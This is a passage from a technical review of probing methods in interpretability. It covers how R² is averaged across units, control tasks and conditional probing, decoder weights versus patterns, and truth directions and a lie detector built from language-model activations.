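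They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature space across networks more than rankings of different spaces. Speaker identity's low ranking in the base version is harder to attribute to the size of its feature space, because that space has about ten times as many columns as the acoustic one.

Removing a feature space also reduces the number of columns, so as a check, Shen and colleagues shuffled its rows instead. This keeps the columns but breaks their connection to the activations. The results were almost the same.

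Replacing the phone probabilities with a single label for each frame lowered R² for both the encoding and the decoding probe. The label discards information about how close the sound was to other phones.

Shen and colleagues also checked how strongly the feature spaces were related. A linear classifier identified the speaker from a frame's acoustics only 6.1% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. They conclude that local acoustic features contain almost no information about the speaker, but the two feature spaces could still share a lot of variance. The pitch of one frame cannot single out one of 250 people because many speakers have similar voices, but if half the variance of pitch were due to differences between speakers, the speaker columns would still explain that half. Removing acoustics and speaker identity together is a more direct way to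 measure how much they share.

### Scaling and averaging over units

A researcher studying thousands of units has to combine their R² values into one. The widely used Python function *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* weights all units equally by default, but can also weight them by their variance. In the two-unit example, f₁ explains all of one unit's variance and none of the other's. The default average is therefore 50% for each feature, while weighting by variance gives 99% and 1%.

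Shen and colleagues define unexplained variance as the residual sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. Their formula does not show whether they added these sums across all 768 units before dividing or calculated a ratio for each unit and averaged the ratios.

Another problem with equal weighting is that the score depends on how the network distributes information among its units. Suppose we replace a₁ and a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2. These contain the same information, but each has a variance of 50.5, of which f₁ explains 99%. The equally weighted score of f₁ therefore rises from 50% to 99%. The variance-weighted score is 99% in both cases, because rotating the activations does not change the total squared error.

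Variance weighting is therefore more consistent, but a single direction can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is a few units with enormous activations for a few tokens. If w is this direction's share of the variance, the unexplained variance of any reconstruction is

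U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained proportion along that direction and U₂ the unexplained proportion of everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, their sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an encoding probe whose features perfectly predicted the activations in every direction except the dominant one, and predicted nothing along that one, would have an R² of about 0.001. A single feature marking the tokens with enormous activations could easily have a higher R².

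Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation. This restores equal weighting, but also its dependence on the choice of units. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction and handle it separately.

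Some scores also include the average activation in the total to be explained. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that its "explained variance" is the share of the activations' squared size that is explained, because the study does not subtract the mean first. For a unit with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, always predicting the mean would score 0.9 on this measure and 0 on R².

Averaging over inputs can also raise a score. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) fits linear models in both directions between features and the activations of networks trained on walks across a grid. Before predicting activations from features, it averages the activations over all inputs that share a state. If half of a unit's variance is among inputs that share a state, features that predict the averages perfectly have an R² of 1 for the averages but only 0.5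 for the individual activations.

### When the effect of a word depends on its role

The models so far add up separate contributions from each feature. With one column per word and one per part of speech, a model predicts the same difference between the noun and the verb for "book" as for "walk". Any departure from this pattern is called an interaction.

*Everyone Was Right* measured such interactions between words and their grammatical class in several language models. Their effect size was below 0.01 at layer 0, where the network has not yet used much context, and between 0.05 and 0.24 in other layers. An encoding model without interaction terms would leave the contribution of these interactions unexplained.

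Interactions are essential when a single list of activations represents a whole sentence. If the activations were just the sum of a contribution from each word, they would be identical for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". So the contribution of "cats" has to depend on whether it is the subject or the object.

A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is one way to do this. It describes an input as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or second position. Each filler and each role has its own vector (list of numbers). The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) give the four products 2, 6, 1 and 3. The predicted activations are

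â = M(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where M is a matrix of weights that turns the sum into one number per unit, and b is a constant for each unit. A researcher chooses the roles and then fits the filler vectors, the role vectors, M and b to minimize the squared error. This is an encoding model, but one that learns part of its feature space.

### Reconstructing activations from fillers and roles

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, first tested this idea on small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The networks compressed a sequence of up to six digits into a single vector, then reproduced the sequence from it. McCoy and colleagues fed each reconstructed vector to the part of the network that writes the output and counted how often the whole sequence was correct. For the simplest type of network, it was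 correct more than 99% of the time when the roles gave each digit's position from both ends, 87% when they gave the position from the left and 11% when they gave the position from the right.

Results were weaker for four networks trained on real sentences, where a "bag of words", in which every word has the same role, reconstructed the vectors almost as well as most of the structured schemes. The clearest exception was a network for judging film reviews that processes each sentence along its syntax tree. Roles based on tree positions reduced its error from 0.27 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is the error for random vectors.

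In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues extended the method to more architectures and to large language models. They trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave letters. Roles based on a letter's position relative to both ends of the sequence averaged at least 97% accuracy for every combination of network and task. A bag of words did poorly on these tasks but succeeded when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which does not require their original order.

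Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours always gave worse results than defining it by its position from both ends, even though it requires 729 roles rather than 21.

For seven language models, McCoy and colleagues reconstructed the activations at the full stop, where information about the preceding sentence tends to collect. They tested the reconstructions with a separate network trained to write out the sentence from the model's real activations. For sentences with varied structures, reconstructions based on the words' linear positions worked better than those based on syntactic roles. The separate network made fewer mistakes with the reconstructions than with the real activations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the language models implement the filler-role structure imperfectly and that the reconstruction removes the imperfections. However, the reconstruction starts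 from the correct words and their positions, so it can restore details that are barely present in the activations and, as they acknowledge, can contain information that the network lacks.

They then replaced the activations at every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, with reconstructions while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar problems. Its behaviour remained largely unchanged. This is stronger evidence than the full-stop test because the model had to use the reconstructions.

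None of these tests shows how much variance the reconstructions explain. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) measures this for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. On held-out sentences, R² was 0.90–0.94 for three sentence-embedding networks and 0.64–0.74 for three language models' activations at the full stop.

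The activations contain no noise, and the subject, verb and object completely determine each sentence. Apart from imperfect fitting, the missing 26–36% of the variance in the language models must therefore come from interactions among these words. For example, the response to "doctor" as the subject might depend on who the object is. A sum of separate filler-role pairs cannot represent such interactions.

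A reconstruction with a lower R² can account for a network's behaviour just as well as one with a higher R². The reconstruction had an R² of only 0.83 for a recurrent network that reversed sequences of six numbers, and 0.99 for a similar network that copied them, but the output was correct every time in both cases. The variance missing from the first reconstruction evidently did not affect performance on the task.

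A high R² alone is not evidence that a word has the same filler vector in every role. In Zhang and McCoy's models, the filler and role vectors are long enough for M to assign an unrelated set of activations to every pair, so the model can fit anything that an ordinary regression with one column per pair could. The better test is to leave certain pairs out of the fitting. McCoy and colleagues fitted the model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still gave good reconstructions for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

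The fitted encoding model can also be turned into a decoding probe without further training. Zhang and McCoy find the subject of a sentence in three steps.

1. Subtract b from the activations and apply an approximate inverse of M, which recovers the sum of tensor products.
2. Multiply the result by a vector chosen to give 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other roles. This leaves the filler vector of the subject.
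3. Compare this vector with those of all the known words and choose the word with the highest score.

In EmbeddingGemma, one of the sentence-embedding networks, this procedure identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an ordinary linear probe. In ModernBERT, it identified the subject 89.6% of the time, while the linear probe did so 99.3% of the time.

For a GRU (a type of recurrent network) that reversed sequences, the reconstruction had an R² of 0.93, and the network produced the correct output from it more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the ordinary probe identified the first number in the sequence only 58.7% of the time, and the derived probe 57.3%. The activations must contain this number, since the network always reproduces it correctly, but a linear probe cannot reliably extract it.

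## Controls for correlated properties in decoding probes

A decoding probe can score well on part of speech by memorising tags or by relying on a confound such as word identity. Researchers have developed several controls for these possibilities, and the first tests how easily a probe memorises.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing probes on labels unrelated to language, and built such a control task for part of speech.

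1. Assign each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies the tags have in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, regardless of the sentence.

A control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "dog" gets the tag for prepositions, for example, it counts as a preposition everywhere. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words absent from its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

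The table shows results for the first of the two context-dependent layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned nearly all the random labels, so it could also have memorised the real ones. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 greatly reduced memorisation and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, mostly did not help.

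Hewitt and Liang also found that the probes made different errors. The large probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspect that an expressive probe combines cues for "plural" and "name" that the network keeps separate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagree, arguing that more accurate probes give a less misleading picture overall and that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Learning a language involves memorising many words, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

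### Why selectivity does not remove a confound

Random labels are unrelated to confounds as well as to grammar, so comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels does not rule out a confound. Suppose a layer contains only one number for each word, positive for words that are usually nouns and negative for words that are usually verbs. A linear probe might tell nouns from verbs with 92% accuracy. With random labels it would get about 50%, because one number per word is not enough to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels. The selectivity would be 42 points, even though the layer has no information about how the sentence uses the word.

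High selectivity is evidence against memorisation by the probe, but not against a confound in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overlooks this distinction when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained network and 35.8% on the random one, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 69.6% and 45.7%. The scores changed with the network, so the control task doesn't measure only the probe's capacity. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity simply because word identity is harder to recover from it.

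Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. In ELMo, the linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on the first context-dependent layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to recover there. It is therefore unclear which layer has more information about part of speech beyond word identity.

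### Baselined probing

A more direct control is to train a second probe on a simpler representation B, such as static word embeddings, and subtract its score:

Perf(A) − Perf(B)

Here Perf is the held-out performance of a probe trained on the representation in brackets. Zhang and Bowman's comparison with an untrained network has this form. Hewitt and Liang made a similar comparison for ELMo, using an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on the untrained LSTM reached 96.3% accuracy, only 0.9 and 0.3 points below probes on the two trained layers.

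Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with fastText, a set of static word embeddings, as the baseline. They measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after the probe's prediction. In English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits before any prediction, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was worse by 0.13 bits.

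Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT cannot actually lose information here, because its activations for a word in context also determine which word it is. They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning that mapping from limited data. The results also depend heavily on the baseline. When they replaced fastText with randomly initialized embeddings trained only on the tagging data, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by 0.52 bits in Turkish.

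Subtracting scores is misleading when the two representations contain different information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) consider a layer that represents only the tags that word identity does not determine. For example, suppose that 92% of words have their usual tag, and that the layer gives the correct tag for the other 8% and nothing for the rest. A probe on word identity alone is right 92% of the time. A probe on the layer alone gets the 8% right and has to guess the rest. If it always guesses the most common tag, and that tag covers an eighth of the other 92%, its accuracy is about 20%. The baselined score is then about −72 points, although the layer contains exactly the information about context that word identity lacks.

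### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline and the activations side by side, written [B; A]. The other receives the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the activations. The conditional score is the difference:

Perf([B; A]) − Perf([B; 0])

In the example, a probe given both word identity and the layer's activations can choose the word's usual tag unless the activations indicate another one, so it is always right. The conditional score is 100 − 92 = 8 points. The activations don't need to contain information that is already in the baseline, and the score is no higher if they do.

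The researcher can replace the zeros with any other constant or leave them out. The conditional score exceeds the baselined score by Perf([B; A]) − Perf(A), which is the improvement from giving the probe the baseline as well as the activations. A large difference therefore means that the layer has lost some of the baseline's information, or has made it harder for the probe to use.

### Information that a probe can use

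Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, places no limit on the computation needed to extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues show that this makes it unsuitable for comparing a network's activations with its input. If no two sentences produce the same activations, BERT's activations for a sentence have as much mutual information with the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Researchers could then use a perfect probe to learn only about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

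Hewitt and colleagues use V-information, a measure that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, for this purpose. V is a family of probes, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about a feature f, given a baseline B, is the average loss of the best probe in the family:

H_V(f | B) = minimum over probes q in V of the average of −log₂ q(f | B)

where q(f | B) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The conditional V-information of the activations is the reduction in this uncertainty when the probe also receives them:

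I_V(A → f | B) = H_V(f | B) − H_V(f | B, A)

For example, if the baseline probe always gave the correct tag a probability of 0.8, the uncertainty would be 0.32 bits. If adding the activations raised the probability to 0.9, the uncertainty would fall to 0.15 bits, so the activations would contribute 0.17 bits.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V is restricted, processing the data can increase V-information. For linear probes, an encrypted message has almost no V-information about its topic, but decrypting it creates some. Alain and Bengio found that linear separability increases in later layers, which is another example of processing increasing V-information.

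Like unique variance, conditional V-information cannot itself be negative, but estimates of it on held-out data can be.

The choice of V also limits the control. Linear probes cannot use all the part-of-speech information in word embeddings, so a later layer can get a positive conditional score just by making the same information linearly decodable.

### What conditional probing found in ELMo and RoBERTa

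Hewitt and colleagues used the network's input embeddings as the baseline and linear classifiers as the probe family. The table gives their results, in bits, for ELMo's two context-dependent layers.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
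| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the difference between the layers falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of layer 1's apparent advantage came from information that was already in the embeddings and that layer 2 had partly lost. Layer 1 still scores slightly higher, although layer 2 had higher selectivity. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional score is lower than the baselined one. This would be impossible with ideal probes and unlimited data, so differences of 0.01 bits are probably too small to interpret.

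Conditioning on the embeddings changed the results more clearly for RoBERTa, a larger network with twelve context-dependent layers. The baselined scores suggested that information about part of speech declines in the later layers. The conditional scores showed that only the information already in the embeddings declines, while the information absent from them persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

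### Random labels in recent studies

Control tasks remain common. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words, as Hewitt and Liang did. But selectivity can be hard to interpret for other kinds of features.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as past tense) and its lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked"). Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers where probes identified the lexeme with 80–100% accuracy. Li and Subramani conclude that this high accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. However, a word form almost always belongs to the same lexeme, so both the real task and the control task largely consist of recognising a word and recalling its label, and selectivity would be low even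 if every word could be identified perfectly from the layer.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used ridge regression to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and frequency, from the activations of ten models. They defined selectivity as the R² for the real values minus the R² for randomly permuted ones. Each word occurs only once in their data, so a probe cannot memorise the values of the test words, and the permuted R² was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting it therefore raises the score, and worse overfitting on permuted values makes a layer look better. For example, a layer with a real R² of 0.40 and a permuted R² of −0.30 gets a selectivity of 0.70.

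Tikhomirova and Wulff's conclusions about depth depended on the measure they used. For five BERT-like models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 30% of cases by R², but in only 7% by selectivity. They also acknowledge that their analysis does not fully separate correlated properties, such as how frequent a word is and how early people learn it.

### Baselines computed from the text

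Researchers increasingly compare probes with classifiers that use only the input text. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tests whether a language model's activations predict the success of its step-by-step reasoning, and uses BERT as the text-only baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a shuffled-label control and a baseline built from the words of each scenario. Its probes outperformed the word baseline in most layers of three models, but not everywhere.

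Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed text baselines for four well-known probing results, including the finding that Llama-2's activations predict the coordinates of places. For places around the world, a baseline that used only the letter sequences in their names had an R² of 0.61, but the published probes did considerably better. For places in New York City, the baseline had an R² of 0.33 and the probes had 0.22 and 0.36, so the probe results are not evidence of an internal map of the city.

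Published probes can also predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Classifiers using only short sequences of words and letters reached 92–98% accuracy, about as high as the probes. The conversations came from language models instructed to play users with these attributes, so the text contained strong cues. Garg notes that the model might still represent its users, but that one cannot tell from these data.

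A text baseline does not always account for a probe's accuracy. In one test, probes trained to distinguish true from false comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the text baseline was at chance.

How much probes outperform text classifiers can depend on the dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe requests and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe or classifier ranks a randomly chosen unsafe request above a randomly chosen safe one (chance is 0.5). On the dataset used for training, the probes reached 0.88–0.93 and the best text classifier reached 0.73. On requests from a different source, the probes reached 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier reached 0.64.

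The baseline's score is also an estimate. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had encountered test questions during training by measuring a probe's advantage over a baseline that accounts for differences in the questions' wording. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, but the baseline's scores across different random splits of the data had a wider spread than the significance test's null distribution. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

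### Conditional probing in recent studies

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) used both random labels and conditional probing. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that looks up users and orders by calling software tools. For each pair of calls, their probe predicted whether the earlier call's output supplied an input to the later one.

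The probe had an AUC of 0.869, while probes trained on random labels averaged 0.491. But a probe using only five numbers that described the position of the calls, such as how far apart they were, reached 0.792, so it would also have easily passed the random-label test. The activations added about 0.08 to the AUC of this position baseline, and 0.04 when the baseline also included the tool names.

Adding activations from an untrained copy of the model lowered the AUC by 0.05. Overfitting is a likely cause, because these activations had 10,240 columns and there were only 1,129 pairs of calls. If the trained model's activations cause similar overfitting, the 0.08 understates their contribution.

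The order of conditioning also matters. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) examines probes that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Grammaticality is correlated with the probability the model assigns to a sentence, which can itself be predicted fairly well from the activations. Adding this probability to a probe that already had the activations made little difference, but this only tests whether probability adds to the activations. Showing that the activations contain information about grammaticality beyond the probability requires starting with the probability and adding the activations.

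Garg applied conditional probing to a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs placed earlier. The baseline recorded which player had placed each disc but ignored all flips. Adding the activations to this baseline changed the accuracy of linear probes by −0.001 when they classified squares as black, white or empty, but raised it by 0.18 when they classified squares as belonging to the player to move, to the opponent or to neither. The activations thus encode the effect of the flips linearly, but relative to whose turn it is.

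Garg also shows that a conditional score can fall because the inputs have become less informative. In a small network trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, the conditional gain in R² for one quantity dropped from 0.58 to 0.31 on a new kind of data. The maximum gain for a linear probe on the full input also dropped, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network's activations provided about 95% of the possible gain in both cases.

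### The same control in both directions

For numerical features, conditional probing has a simple relation to unique variance, which Garg derives. Suppose the probe predicts a feature f with a normal distribution of fixed variance ½ around its best guess f̂. The negative natural logarithm of the probability density is then (f − f̂)² plus a constant, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the squared error. It follows that

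I_V(A → f | B) = Var(f) × [R²(B, A) − R²(B)]

The term in square brackets is the unique variance of the activations in a regression that predicts the feature.

For a single unit, controlling for a confound leads to the same conclusion in either direction. Let a be the activation, f the feature and c the control. The partial correlation between a and f is the correlation that remains after regressing both on c:

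r(a, f | c) = (r_af − r_ac r_fc) / √[(1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_fc²)]

Swapping a and f leaves the formula unchanged. In the earlier speech example, controlling for the speaker's sex gives a partial correlation between the unit's activation and pitch of (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / √(0.75 × 0.36) = 0.385.

| | Encoding: predict activation | Decoding: predict pitch |
|---|---|---|
| R² from sex alone | 0.250 | 0.640 |
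| R² after adding pitch or activation | 0.361 | 0.693 |
| Gain | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| Gain as a share of what sex left unexplained | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The gains differ because sex explains more of the variance of pitch than of the activation. Each gain, as a share of the variance that sex leaves unexplained, equals the squared partial correlation, 0.385² = 0.148. The significance test for the added variable is also identical in both regressions, so reversing the regression cannot remove a confound.

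With many units, the two directions can give very different results. Suppose we remove the control from the feature and from all the activations by least squares, and express what remains of the activations as uncorrelated principal components. Component i has variance λᵢ and a correlation of ρᵢ with what remains of the feature. The shares of the remaining variance that each direction explains are

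decoding: Σ ρᵢ²

encoding: Σ λᵢρᵢ² / Σ λᵢ

where the encoding score weights units by their variance. A decoding probe adds up the squared correlations regardless of how much each component varies. An encoding model averages them, weighted by variance. The disagreement between decoding and encoding scores can therefore persist after controlling for a confound.

With unlimited data, the two scores are either both zero or both positive, but they can differ substantially in size. A ridge penalty on the decoder can reduce this difference because it shrinks the contribution of low-variance components most.

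Li and Subramani found that a very small number of components accounted for 95% of the variance of the activations in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, apparently because a few units had extremely large values. Linear probes still identified the inflection of English words with roughly 90–100% accuracy in those layers. The probes may have relied on the many directions that share the remaining 5% of the variance, but Li and Subramani did not test which directions the probes used.

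## What a fitted direction means, and what removing it removes

A linear decoding probe has one weight per unit. Researchers often treat these weights as the network's "direction" for a feature, and use them to pick out the units that represent the feature or to delete the feature from the activations. An encoding model also has one weight per unit for each feature, but these weights can point in quite a different direction from the probe's, even with unlimited data.

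### Decoder weights and patterns

Suppose a layer has two units. One responds to a signal s plus a disturbance d, and the other responds only to the disturbance:

a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d

The signal s and the disturbance are independent and each have variance 1. The best decoder for s has weights (1, −1), because a₁ − a₂ recovers s exactly. An encoding model that predicts the two units from s has weights (1, 0).

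Although a₂ has nothing to do with the signal, the decoder needs it to cancel the disturbance in a₁, much as the noise feature corrected the total power feature in the earlier example of suppression. Anyone who read the decoder's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that a₂ matters as much as a₁ and falls when the signal rises. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two voxels that have correlated noise, where the voxel without any information gets a large negative weight.

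Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a formula that converts a decoder's weights w into a pattern p, which describes how the activations change with the signal:

p = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and ŝ is the decoder's output. In the example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The decoder's output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the same as the encoding weights.

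Each entry of Σw is the covariance of one unit with the decoder's output. The pattern therefore contains the weights for predicting each unit from that output. Neuroscientists use it to locate information in the brain. For example, *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* converts its decoder's weights into such a pattern before examining which parts of the cortex distinguish two directions of motion.

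For a least-squares decoder, w = Σ⁻¹Cov(a, s), so Σw is the covariance of each unit with the signal. The pattern then has the same direction as the weights of an encoding model whose only feature is s. It also shares that model's main weakness, since anything correlated with s affects it. If s and d had a correlation of 0.5, the decoder would still be (1, −1), but the pattern would be (1.5, 0.5), and a₂ would seem to respond to the signal.

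With decoders for both s and d, a joint version of the formula corrects this: P = ΣW Cov(ŝ)⁻¹, where W has one column of weights per decoder and Cov(ŝ) is the covariance matrix of their outputs. If the decoders are perfect, P equals the weights of a joint encoding model, so the pattern for s is (1, 0) again. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this joint formula to work out which brain areas contributed to its speech decoders.

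Reading the signal from the activations requires the decoder, while changing the signal requires the pattern. Adding the pattern, (1, 0), to the activations raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged, whereas adding the decoder, (1, −1), raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1.

### Sparse probes and near-identical units

Some researchers look for the few units that matter most by training a probe with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. When units are correlated, which of them keep nonzero weights can be arbitrary, just as with correlated features.

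Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined an earlier claim that a small set of units in language models is associated with false answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and used only the questions it answered correctly every time or never. They trained lasso probes on 348,160 units to distinguish the two kinds of question. For three collections of questions, the probes kept 4 to 10 units and had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.97 on held-out data.

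The choice of units was much less reliable than these scores suggest. Of the 22 units chosen across the three collections, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit that the probe had not chosen. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probes to resampled data, two probes shared on average only 45–69% of the units that at least one of them had chosen. A ridge penalty ranked only 3 of the 22 units near the top, but this is weaker evidence, because ridge can rank an important unit low if it has near-copies.

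Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes can detect false answers but do not identify a unique set of units behind them. A pattern would be less arbitrary here, because units that are nearly copies of each other have almost the same covariance with the probe's output and so get almost the same value, whichever of them the lasso kept.

### The difference between class means

Another common way to find a direction, which requires no classifier, is to average the activations over all inputs that have a feature and subtract the average over those that lack it. This gives the same direction as an encoding model with a single binary feature. If the feature is coded as +1 and −1, least squares predicts the average of each group, as it did for nouns and verbs, so each unit's weight is half the difference between the averages.

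The difference in means therefore has the weakness of every encoding model with one feature. Suppose the activations depend on two binary features:

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions of the two features. Each feature is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and their correlation is r. Among the inputs with f₁ = +1, the average of f₂ is r, so the average activation is v₁ + rv₂. Among those with f₁ = −1, it is −(v₁ + rv₂). Half the difference is

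v₁ + rv₂

Statisticians call the unwanted term rv₂ omitted-variable bias, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. A joint regression on both features recovers v₁ exactly unless r is 1 or −1.

The bias can be larger than the effect of interest. If the labels agree for 90% of inputs, r is 0.8. With v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2), half the difference in means computed from the labels for f₁ is (1, 1.6), which is 58° from v₁ but only 32° from v₂.

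A decoding probe can also mix correlated features. Without noise, it could read f₁ from the first unit alone. But if each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1, the best linear decoder for f₁ has a weight of 0.33 on the first unit and 0.22 on the second. The second unit responds only to f₂, but the decoder uses it because f₂ provides further evidence about f₁.

### Directions for truth

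Several studies have looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. One of the first probes for such a direction was trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and failed on statements with "not". Critics concluded that it had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in its training data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with an encoding model. They collected statements on six topics, with an affirmative and a negated dataset for each, and recorded a language model's activations at the final full stop. They then approximated the activations as

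â = μᵢ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. μᵢ is the average activation for dataset i. Each dataset contains only affirmative or only negated statements, so μᵢ also includes any direct effect of negation. Least squares gives the two directions t_G, which is the general effect of truth, and t_P, which is an effect of truth that reverses when the statement is negated.

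In a dataset of affirmative statements, p is always 1, so τ and τp are identical. The omitted-feature formula then applies with r = 1, and the difference in means gives t_G + t_P. For negated statements, it gives t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular and equally long, these two directions would also be perpendicular, and projecting negated statements onto the direction learned from affirmative ones would not separate true from false. If the dataset has equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements, τ and τp are uncorrelated, and the regression can separate their effects.

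The results fit this account. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, on topics left out of the fitting. t_P worked for affirmative statements but misclassified nearly all negated ones. A principal component analysis, which did not use the equation, found two main directions of truth-related variation. Their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93.

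Bürger and colleagues also built a lie detector from t_G and compared it with ordinary logistic regression on all the activations.

| Test data | Detector based on t_G | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Role-played conversations | 95% | 79% |

Logistic regression was slightly better on data that resembled the training data, but worse on new kinds of statements. One possible reason is that a decoder learns to cancel the disturbances in its training data, which may differ from those in other data. However, the detector based on t_G also adjusts for negation and statement length, and its final step fits weights to only two numbers. Any of these differences could explain its advantage. The conversation test also used only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

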